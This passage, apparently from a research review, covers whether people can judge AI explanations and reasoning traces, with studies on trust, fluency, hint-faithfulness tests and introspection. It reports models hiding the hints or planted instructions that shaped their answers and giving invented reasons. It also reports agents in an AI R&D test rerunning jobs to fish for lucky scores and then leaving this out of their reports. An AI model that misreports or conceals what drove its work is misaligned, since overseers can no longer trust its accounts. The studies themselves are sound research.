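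| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer did not need an explanation, as one would expect if explanations matter mainly to people who can't check the answer. Palod and colleagues recommend the two-sided explanation for people who are unsure whether they can solve a problem. It did best among those who thought they might solve it with time. Among those who could not solve it, the full trace did slightly better and had a lower false trust rate (43.9 per cent compared with 45.9). Neither result is firm, because the study divided only 25 people three ways.

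### The explanations people found helpful

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83 per cent of one-sided explanations, 72.4 per cent of two-sided ones, 64 per cent of summaries and 56.5 per cent of R1's full traces. V3, a different model, had written the one-sided explanations without seeing R1's trace. Participants therefore most often said yes to explanations from a model that had no information about how R1 reached its answer.

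People relied heavily on whether they found a full trace helpful, although this was only a weak clue to whether the answer was right. They accepted the answer 86.7 per cent of the time when they found the trace helpful, and 35.6 per cent of the time when they didn't. The paper's figures imply that about 55 per cent of the answers in the first group were right, compared with about 44 per cent in the second.

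### More trust without better answers

In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), people could question the AI system as well as read its answers. The 559 participants answered ten logic questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, with a chat window beside the questions. One group received only answers from GPT-5, and another also received a summary of its reasoning. A third group read a full reasoning trace first, then pressed a button if they wanted to see the answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI system was right five times out of ten.

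| | Answer only | Answer and summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions right, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries raised participants' trust modestly but did not improve their scores. This is the most reliable result, because both groups used GPT-5 and saw its answers straight away. Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that both summaries and full traces would improve scores.

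The lower score with full traces is harder to interpret. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full traces, so this group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b. Both models were right on five of the ten questions, but participants could send as many messages as they liked, and GPT-5 may have handled follow-up questions better. The button was another difference between the groups. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but argue that the button should, if anything, have helped people by giving them time to think before they saw the answer. Even so, the study can't separate the effect of reading a long trace from that of using a different model.

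Participants in all three groups overestimated their scores by about two questions. Their estimates were almost unrelated to their actual scores (correlations of 0.07 to 0.10), and neither kind of trace improved the match. People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking when working with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others (a correlation of 0.18).

How participants said they worked may explain why the traces helped so little. In the full-trace group, 35 per cent mostly took the model's answer, and only 21 per cent worked out their own answer first and compared the two. In the summary group, the figures were 28 and 29 per cent. Some people found the full traces a burden. One called them "so incredibly long", and another asked the model to "dumb it down".

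Explanations seemed to help people judge answers in the exam study but not in the logic study. This could be chance, because the exam study was small. Another possible reason is that people could work on the logic questions unaided, whereas those with the exam problems mostly had only the explanation to go on. All three groups in the logic study scored higher than the AI system alone.

### Sounding certain

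If readers judge an answer by how its explanation sounds, a statement of confidence should make them more likely to accept it. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 68 people and simple factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each answer came with a few steps of reasoning, which ended with a confident sentence such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", a hesitant version of it, or neither. People accepted 96 per cent of answers with the confident sentence, 91 per cent with neither and 84 per cent with the hesitant one.

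The sentence is in the first person and describes a mental state, much like the confident "I know" that a robot might use. In the much larger experiment by Cohn and colleagues, replacing "the system" with "I" had no detectable effect on overall trust. Unlike a pronoun, a statement of certainty indicates how far to rely on the answer. Here, the certain and hesitant sentences gave readers no such guidance, because the researchers paired both kinds with good and bad reasoning alike.

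Sun and colleagues put a deliberate flaw in half of the reasoning they showed people. People accepted 86 per cent of the answers with flawed reasoning, compared with 94 per cent of the rest. Their greater scepticism about flawed reasoning may not have helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. In the published example, the flawed version places Miami in California but still correctly concludes that it isn't on the West Coast, so anyone who rejected the answer because of that flaw rejected a right answer.

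A statement of certainty can help if it contains real information. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, measured by the probability it assigned to its answer. The 301 participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

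One way to score such estimates is to measure how often a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. People who read the models' usual explanations scored 59 to 60 per cent, while the models' own confidence scored 75 to 78 per cent. The models therefore had information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached the reader. Participants in Fernandes and colleagues' study were about as poor at telling which of their own answers were right, scoring 56 to 59 per cent.

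Steyvers and colleagues then varied how confident and how long the explanations were. Each one stated that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and was either long, short or limited to that statement (typically 115, 34 and 9 words for GPT-3.5). People gave higher estimates when the model sounded surer and when the explanation was longer. But the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with the statement alone, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one.

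When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, so that "not sure" went with a low probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models. This was a re-analysis, not a test of a working system. The matched wording also didn't make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it. Knowing that an answer is doubtful might still be useful in a hospital, where a nurse who gets a doubtful warning can check the patient.

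### Noticing errors in the reasoning

People may also judge an answer by looking for faults in the argument for it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to look for such faults. Each person saw a picture and description of a social situation, a model's moral verdict on it, and step-by-step reasoning for that verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some had a planted error. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and how far they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

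| Planted error | Reported an error | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Most people in Park's study noticed contradictions, whereas people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues usually accepted wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations. One likely reason is that Park's participants were asked directly about errors, which a nurse in the middle of a shift usually will not be.

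Missing steps are harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six models and found that missing steps were the most common fault, appearing in roughly 56 to 68 per cent of cases. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since people also leave out steps that seem too obvious to mention. Participants who missed an error trusted the system almost as much (3.12) as people who had read sound reasoning (3.23), while those who reported an error trusted it much less (1.99).

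Tone also affected how often people reported errors. The researchers made some of the reasoning hesitant, with words such as "might" and "perhaps", made some confident, with words such as "definitely" and "obvious", and left some neutral. People reported an error in 50.4 per cent of cases with hesitant reasoning, 47 per cent with neutral reasoning and 40.5 per cent with confident reasoning. Trust and agreement with the verdict hardly changed.

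Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. The percentages are too low to cover only the flawed reasoning, so they must also include the sound reasoning, where any reported error is a false alarm. A confident tone may therefore have made people less willing to report errors in general, as well as less likely to notice real ones. The drop was largest for missing steps, which suggests that people missed at least some real errors.

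Under better conditions, people can spot errors very well by reading a model's reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people from university classes and showed them GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, sometimes with a planted error. When the reasoning was plain and step by step, people found the exact step containing the error 95.5 per cent of the time and wrongly reported errors in only 7.7 per cent of error-free traces. When the model first set out a plan and then carried it out, they found the error 57.1 per cent of the time and wrongly reported errors in 19.2 per cent of error-free traces.

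Lim and colleagues stress that people still preferred the format with a plan, but only slightly, with 13 choosing it and 11 choosing the plain steps. The gap in finding errors is much larger, although each percentage comes from only about 25 judgments. The traces were also short, averaging about four steps, and participants knew they were looking for a mistake. R1's trace for the integral was many times longer and included several interruptions to check earlier work.

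Similar problems arise when people review an AI agent's actions rather than its answers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a test in which people reviewed the steps of an agent that operates a computer for its user. Six participants accepted a wrong outcome because the process seemed reasonable, and some pointed to the evidence on the screen. But that evidence may not support the result, and a sensible series of steps can still miss one of the user's requirements.

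### When the user knows something the system does not

A nurse may know that a patient felt dizzy this morning, while the robot's records contain nothing about it. The robot could then reason correctly from those records and still reach the wrong conclusion, so the nurse would have to overrule it without finding any fault in its argument.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, created this situation with 752 people who played hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, the participant and the AI system both had scores for education and experience. For the next 20, the participant also had a score for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others in the formula for the right decision. The researchers told participants that the AI system didn't have this score. Participants made a decision, saw the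 system's recommendation and then made a final decision. Some also saw a brief or extensive version of the system's reasoning.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

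People sensibly agreed with the system less once they knew a score it lacked, but seeing its reasoning weakened this adjustment. The reasoning could not contain anything about that score, and participants had already decided for themselves before they read it. They still gave the reasoning more weight and benefited less from knowing the score.

The loss is probably somewhat smaller than it looks in the table. The gain is the difference in accuracy between the two halves of the experiment, and Chen, Gao and Liang note that showing the reasoning led to modest improvements when people and the system had the same information. The gain may therefore be smaller partly because people who saw the reasoning started out more accurate. People in every group still gained a good deal from the extra score.

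In the hiring experiment, extensive reasoning raised agreement no more than brief reasoning did. The brief version already gave a complete line of reasoning, and the extensive version added others that reached the same recommendation. Steyvers and colleagues had found that longer explanations raised confidence, but their shortest version gave no reasons.

### Processing fluency

A well-written argument might persuade people whether or not it is right, because people tend to mistake the ease of taking in information, which psychologists call processing fluency, for a sign of truth. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which people judged whether statements printed in black or yellow letters on a white background were true. They judged the black statements, which were easy to read, true more often than chance, regardless of whether they were true, while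 their judgments of the yellow statements were at chance. *Illusory implications* explains that people also rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, partly because repetition makes it easier to process.

*People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims* reports that fluency influences people most when they have little other information, as was the case for most people judging R1's exam answers. *Make It Short and Easy* points out that fluency also feels pleasant, which leads people to evaluate things more favourably.

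Fernandes and colleagues use this second finding to explain why people overestimated their scores. Both kinds of trace made the chat more interesting and exciting to use, and people who rated its appeal higher overestimated their scores more. Trust did not predict overestimation once the researchers accounted for appeal. They suggest that people enjoyed a smooth exchange and took it as a sign that they were doing well. However, appeal and trust were closely correlated (0.65), so the analysis can't fully separate their effects. The researchers also measured appeal after the task, so people who believed they had done well may have rated the whole experience more generously.

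None of these experiments with language models varied how easy an explanation was to read while keeping its content the same, as Reber and Schwarz did by changing the colour of the letters. Several results also don't fit the theory well. A summary should be easier to read than a full trace, but people accepted fewer of R1's answers when they saw summaries than when they saw full traces. Long explanations raised confidence in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, although 115 words take more effort to read than nine. People may instead take length as a sign of thoroughness, or respond simply because a reason is given, as they sometimes do with empty explanations.

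Explanations that are easy to follow can also help people find mistakes. In a study by Lim and colleagues, participants rated the plain step-by-step format the easiest to understand and were best at finding the errors planted in it.

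## Do the explanations describe what the system did?

People can often find a planted error in a short chain of reasoning when they look for one. But even reasoning without errors may not be what led the system to act as it did. Suppose the hospital robot explains, "I believed the corridor was blocked, so I turned back." This would be wrong if the robot had turned back to recharge. If the robot turned back because its map marked the corridor as blocked, the explanation might still be wrong, because robots may not have beliefs. Researchers can find out by experiment what made a system act, but whether it has beliefs depends largely on what counts as a belief.

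### Planting a hint

Nobody can simply read a language model's reasons from the billions of numbers that produce its behaviour, so researchers test its explanations by introducing a likely cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint towards a particular wrong answer, and select the cases where the model switches to that answer. The hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

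*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and others biased models' answers with, for example, a suggestion from a supposed expert. The models' step-by-step explanations didn't mention the bias. In 2025 Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic tested whether two models trained to write long reasoning traces would mention hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length is not a sign that it discloses what influenced the answer.

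Young then ran the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. A hint in the text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models did not reliably do better. R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a looser standard of acknowledgement could all have contributed, so a faithfulness rate depends on the test as well as the model.

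The standard for counting an acknowledgement matters a great deal. Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor", and three other models voted on the traces where it found none.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the word search and vote |
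|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question marks this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A trace might include a mention of the professor and a statement that the model will work out the answer independently, then end with the professor's answer. The word search would count this as an acknowledgement, but the judge might not. The judge's standard seems better for users, because such a trace makes it look as if the professor's opinion didn't affect the answer.

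Some of the switches may also have happened by chance. In a sixth version of the test, Young added no text and only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and 186 answers still switched to it. If 186 of the 650 switches that followed the hint about an earlier conversation also happened by chance, the hint would have caused only 464. The acknowledgement rate would then be about 50 per cent instead of 35.5.

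Many users see only the final answer, which mentions the hint less often than the trace does. In a rough keyword count, the traces mentioned the hint about 87.5 per cent of the time and the answers 28.6 per cent. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young thinks the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. Answers are usually much shorter than traces, though, and a keyword count can't show whether a model hid the hint or left it out for brevity, but in either case someone who reads only the answer doesn't learn about it.

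### Planting a line of reasoning

The hint tests show that a trace can leave out a cause. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put a cause into the trace and checked whether the model would later report it. The researchers asked three models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item, such as Einstein, that the models normally included more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers then began the model's trace with a line telling it to avoid that item. The "extreme" version gave hatred of humans as the reason, while the "plausible" version gave a milder one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model why it had left the item out.

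| | Still listed the item: extreme | Still listed the item: plausible | Admitted the reason: extreme | Admitted the reason: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The planted line had a large effect that matched its meaning. Models given a line against Einstein left him out. Kambhampati and colleagues had warned that intermediate text need not mean what it appears to mean, but in these models it often did, at least when it contained a direct instruction.

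The models' later explanations were much less faithful. When asked about Einstein, they typically gave respectable reasons, such as covering a range of scientific fields. One model acknowledged the planted instruction in its "private" thinking section, so at least in that case the model could still have reported it.

Hao and colleagues call this concealment. As further evidence, they found that Qwen3-8B's internal activity during these explanations partly matched patterns associated with flattery and dishonesty. But they compared different traits and list items, not invented explanations with honest ones, so the same patterns might appear whenever the model politely answers a question about itself.

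The admission rates are also uncertain, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers asked the follow-up question after every planted line or only when the model had left out the item. R1 still listed the item in 43.6 per cent of the plausible cases, and in those it had no omission to explain. If its reported admission rate of 35 per cent includes those cases, R1 could have admitted the reason in as many as 63 per cent of the cases where it did leave the item out. This matters much less for the extreme lines, where even R1's rate would stay below 7 per cent.

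The nurse who asks the robot why it turned back is in the same position as someone asking about Einstein. If a language model chose the route, the trace it produced at the time is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, though the hint tests show that the trace may also be incomplete.

### Reports about internal states

A model might also explain itself by detecting its own internal state, as people believe they do when they report a thought. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Anthropic's Claude models using "concept injection". He recorded a model's internal activity while it processed text in capital letters, then subtracted its activity for a control text to get a pattern that represents capitals. He added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed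 an injected thought.

When researchers injected a concept into Claude Opus 4.1's internal activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought, it sometimes said that it did. In one case, it added that the thought seemed to involve loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have guessed this. With the best settings, it detected and correctly identified the concept about 20 per cent of the time.

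Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

- It is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- This influence stays inside the model and doesn't come from the model reading its own earlier output.
- The model has registered the state as its own before putting it into words, which rules out simply blurting out a word that the injection made likely.

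He has only indirect evidence for the last condition. He also warns that models still usually fail, and that they add to their correct reports details that nobody can verify, such as a thought feeling "overly intense".

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model's task was closer to explaining an action. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model said it was an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before that reply, the model said the word was intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state. The claim of intention was still false, because Lindsey had written the word himself.

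Later studies disagree about how much information such reports contain. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reproduced the effect in two large open models but found that the models detected that something had been injected and could not identify what it was. Their guesses tended to be ordinary, pleasant, concrete things such as an apple. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that under some prompts a model's responses do contain information about which concept was injected. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports an intervention and where in the text it locates the intervention. This is good evidence that some reports have real internal causes and are not just imitations of how people talk about their thoughts.

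Injections can also corrupt a model's account of what it is doing. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers asked models for a haiku on one topic while injecting another, such as quarks or antibiotics. When they made the models quote the request back, the injection changed the quotation in all six models. If a user asked such a model why it had written about quarks, it might answer that the user had requested it, and that answer would be consistent with its internal state.

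*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed. One team found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model could from the same behavioural data. Another found that models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models'. In most of these experiments, a model has to notice a disturbance that researchers created. A model that can do this can't necessarily explain why it chose one action over another under normal conditions, which is harder.

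### When one model explains another system

A language model that turns another program's output into prose can't introspect on that program's decision, and it may misread the information it receives or add to it.

*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model's explanations with fill-in-the-blank templates. The explanations concerned programs that assessed loan applications and diabetes risk. The researchers instructed the language model to rely only on the information provided. Nine experts and 11 laypeople rated 20 pairs of answers, although not everyone rated every pair.

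| Average rating from 1 to 5 | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness: experts | 2.94 | 4.19 |
| Usefulness: laypeople | 2.49 | 3.94 |
| Factual correctness: experts | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| Factual correctness: laypeople | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Both groups found the language model's explanations more useful than the templates. Experts rated them less accurate, while laypeople saw no significant difference. The language model did worst when explaining which facts had mattered most to the decision, where experts rated its accuracy 2.35 and the templates' 4.55. The data for these explanations came from a bar chart whose direction the designers had flipped to make it easier for people to read. The prompt explained the flip, but the model sometimes followed the usual convention and treated a point in the applicant's favour as a point against.

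The overall accuracy ratings are not very reliable, because raters within each group barely agreed with one another. Experts agreed somewhat more about the bar-chart explanations, where the difference was also largest. Laypeople still preferred the language model's version of these explanations.

In *Explaining Explanations using Large Language Models*, Lungu and Trăușan-Matu (2025) gave ChatGPT, Claude and Llama the outputs of standard explanation methods for a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One method lists the words that are enough to determine the program's decision, but doesn't show whether each word counts towards a positive or negative rating. A "not" on the list could come from "not bad" or from "would not watch again". The language models usually chose an interpretation anyway and presented it as part of the explanation.

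A more serious error occurred when the program misclassified a review. Claude sometimes recognised the review's true sentiment and gave reasons for it, although the program had predicted the opposite. When the researchers told Claude the program's prediction, it changed the prediction it stated but kept nearly all the same reasons. They didn't see this problem with ChatGPT or Llama. They judged the outputs by reading them, so they can't say how common the error is.

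GPT-4 made a similar error in Zhang and colleagues' rescue task when it did not have the path through the decision tree. A language model that can justify a sensible decision is most likely to make this error when the system behaves badly, which is when a user most needs an accurate explanation.

### Reports that leave out the awkward parts

An explanation can mislead without containing a false statement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two AI agents, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a new training method for language models. The researchers compared the results with a recently published method that neither agent had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently copied older techniques, and achieved 15 per cent of the published method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training.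 Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

The agents' reports made their work look better than it was. When progress stalled, both agents reran almost identical training, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report left them out. The new methods had little effect, but both reports described them in detail and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

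As in Young's tests, the working text was more candid than the text meant for the reader. Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether this was cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. In any case, researchers had to check everything themselves. They had the transcripts and the expertise to interpret them, but a manager who received only the report would have had neither.

An older experiment suggests that ordinary readers would often miss false explanations. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine that they were reporters choosing headlines with help from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. For some headlines, the researchers had told the model to give a false explanation. When people rated each response separately, they trusted the assistant about equally whatever kind of explanation it gave. When they compared responses side by side, they ranked those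 with false explanations lower.

People usually see one explanation at a time, so the separate ratings are closer to normal use. But the study compared deliberate lies with ordinary explanations that nobody had checked against the real causes of the headlines, which limits what it shows about faithfulness. People may have ranked the lies lower only because the lies made less sense, in which case a plausible falsehood would rank higher.

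### Can a machine believe anything?

A critic could object that "I believed" is false even if the map's record of a blocked corridor did make the robot turn round. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) sets out three views on whether language models have mental states and whether users should talk as if they do. He leaves aside whether the models are conscious.

On the "mindless machines" view, language models have no mental states, so every explanation containing "I believe" is false, however well it matches the log. One common argument for this view is that a language model is "just" predicting the next word, which leaves nothing for beliefs to explain. Shevlin replies that most information-processing systems have several correct descriptions. When a person detects heat, the brain is comparing the firing rates of nerve cells, but the person is still monitoring the temperature.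 This reply defeats only the argument from word prediction, and someone could still deny that a model has beliefs on other grounds, such as that its internal states lack the right connection to the things they are supposed to be about.

The "mere roleplay" view treats the mental language as literally false but useful, like talk about a character in a play. On this view, a mentalistic explanation misleads only people who take it literally. The nurse, for example, predicts the robot's route from what it "wants" without believing that it wants anything. Shevlin sees two difficulties with this view. First, companies design some chatbots to make this detachment hard to maintain, using emotional language and a show of friendship. Second, an actor's real intentions normally explain what a character does, so if nothing in the model has intentions, it is unclear why treating the character as an agent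 predicts the model's behaviour so well.

Shevlin is most sympathetic to treating language models as "minimal cognitive agents", which may have beliefs and desires to some degree. He distinguishes shallow mental states from deep ones. People ascribe shallow states mainly from stable patterns of behaviour. For example, they might say that a colleague who keeps buying lottery tickets wants to win. Deep states, such as nausea, depend on particular bodily or brain processes, so a machine is much less likely to have them. He suggests that a language model could justifiably ascribe shallow beliefs and desires to itself but shouldn't claim emotions or bodily sensations. By this standard, Pisaneschi and colleagues' robot might be justified in saying "I believe I'm at the bookshelf", but not in its remark about a cosy place to rest.

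On this view, evidence that a model believes something has to come from how it behaves over time, and the phrase "I believe" in its output is not enough. Models learn from human writing, which is full of such phrases, so they would use them whether or not they had beliefs. Shevlin gives the example of a Claude model that ran a vending-machine business in Anthropic's offices and said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

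The view also applies more easily to language models than to many robots. Shevlin doubts that a chess computer's "beliefs" are much like a person's, because they concern only chess, whereas a language model can combine information from almost any subject. Route-planning software looks more like the chess computer. If a robot uses a language model to describe the planner's decisions in the first person, the component that most plausibly has beliefs did not choose the route.

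Part of this disagreement, like part of the dispute over whether such systems have reasons, is about the meaning of a word. On all three views, a user can ask whether a stored record of a blocked corridor made the robot turn back. If it didn't, "I believed the corridor was blocked, so I turned back" is a bad explanation on all of them, and replacing "I believed" with "the map showed" wouldn't fix it.

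### Making a system sound less capable than it is

Plain wording can mislead too. Saying that a system "just" predicts words may accurately describe how it produces text but give people a poor idea of what it can do. This error becomes more serious as systems improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Even the agents that failed Epoch AI's test belong to a generation that, according to Owen and Bye, scores far better than models would have a year earlier, so a warning about what a model can't do may soon be out of date.

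Underestimating a system can also put its users at risk. Suppose a laboratory describes an agent like Fable 5 only as a program that runs training jobs and records the scores. A supervisor who accepts this would watch for crashes and faulty records, but would have little reason to suspect that the agent was rerunning jobs to get a lucky score. She would be better prepared if she were told "It is trying to get a high score", whether or not the agent literally tries to do anything.

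## Can different wording or presentation reduce misplaced trust?

A hospital usually can't change the language model behind its robot, but it may be able to change what nurses see. It could add a warning to every explanation, show how certain the model is, or replace the written explanation with a diagram. Any of these might make nurses trust the robot less, but that helps only if they mainly stop following bad advice.

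Suppose the robot gives 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the hospital then adds the warning "This advice may contain errors". The numbers in this table are invented, and each arrow points from the value before the warning to the value after it.

| Invented numbers | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice (80) | 72 → 54 | 8 → 26 |
| Wrong advice (20) | 16 → 12 | 4 → 8 |

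With the warning, nurses accept a quarter less wrong advice (12 pieces instead of 16), but also a quarter less right advice (54 instead of 72). Bad decisions, meaning right advice rejected plus wrong advice accepted, therefore rise from 24 to 38. The false trust rate, the share of accepted advice that is wrong, stays at 18 per cent because the nurses are no better at telling good advice from bad. The warning prevents 4 acceptances of wrong advice and causes 18 rejections of right advice, so it would be worthwhile only if accepting a piece of wrong advice did more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a piece of right advice. A better remedy might reduce the wrong advice accepted from 16 to 6 and keep the right advice accepted at 72.

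### Warnings, highlights and missing answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both kinds of error. Their 400 participants answered two hard questions from the law-school entrance test and guessed the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. After each answer they saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their minds. The researchers analysed only cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer, since agreement would otherwise show nothing about reliance. One group saw plain advice, and the others each saw one of three remedies:

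- A disclaimer after every answer reminded people to verify the information.
- Highlighting marked the words to which the model had given a low probability.
- An implicit answer argued for one option without naming it, so people had to work out which one it supported.

| Law-school questions | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
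| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three remedies reduced over-reliance here, but only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio the researchers used to measure appropriate reliance (p = 0.04). Highlighting and the implicit answer also seemed to make people less likely to follow correct advice, although these effects were not statistically significant. If the model were right in 90 per cent of disagreements and people behaved the same way, those shown highlighting would choose correctly in 53 per cent of them, compared with 64 per cent for those shown plain advice.

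The disclaimer's success is puzzling, because the same sentence followed every answer and couldn't indicate which ones were wrong. It may have prompted people to reconsider a question they could reason through. The result may also have been luck, since each person answered only two of these questions, the disclaimer didn't significantly improve the ratio on the jars, and final scores didn't differ significantly between the groups. Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

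The ratio also has a weakness, because it can be high even for someone who ignores nearly all the useful advice. A person who follows 2 per cent of right advice and 1 per cent of wrong advice gets a ratio of 2, which is better than any group in the table.

With the jars, the implicit answer left out the final calculation. The share of people who moved their guess at all towards helpful advice fell from 91 to 67 per cent, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85 to 57 per cent, apparently because some people didn't think the calculation was worth doing.

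### Saying "I'm not sure"

A model can hedge one answer and not the next, so hedges could in principle show people where to be careful. People do respond to hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88 per cent with "I'm sure it's".

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) used yes-or-no medical questions to test hedges on 404 people. A fictional search engine answered half the questions correctly. For one group it hedged half its answers in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), and for another it hedged half impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). It hedged right and wrong answers equally often.

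| | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% |

Overall, people who saw first-person hedges answered 72.8 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 63.9 per cent for people who saw no hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges scored 67.9 per cent, which was not significantly better than the score with no hedges. People with no AI system scored 74.2 per cent, so first-person hedges made up for most, but not all, of the accuracy lost by using a search engine that was wrong half the time.

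The hedges were placed at random, so people couldn't tell from them which answers were wrong. The hedges most likely helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people reported using their own internet search for 34 per cent of hedged answers and 23 per cent of unhedged ones. Searching works for a medical fact, but a nurse who reads "I'm not sure, but this patient may fall" can't look up whether the patient will fall.

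Much of the first-person group's advantage came from answers without a hedge. The group accepted 56 per cent of wrong unhedged answers, while the impersonal group accepted 67 per cent, the same as people who never saw a hedge. Perhaps seeing "I'm not sure" on some questions made people wary of the system in general. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again, and more of its members attributed the uncertainty to the system's own limitations. This breakdown was exploratory, so the difference needs another test.

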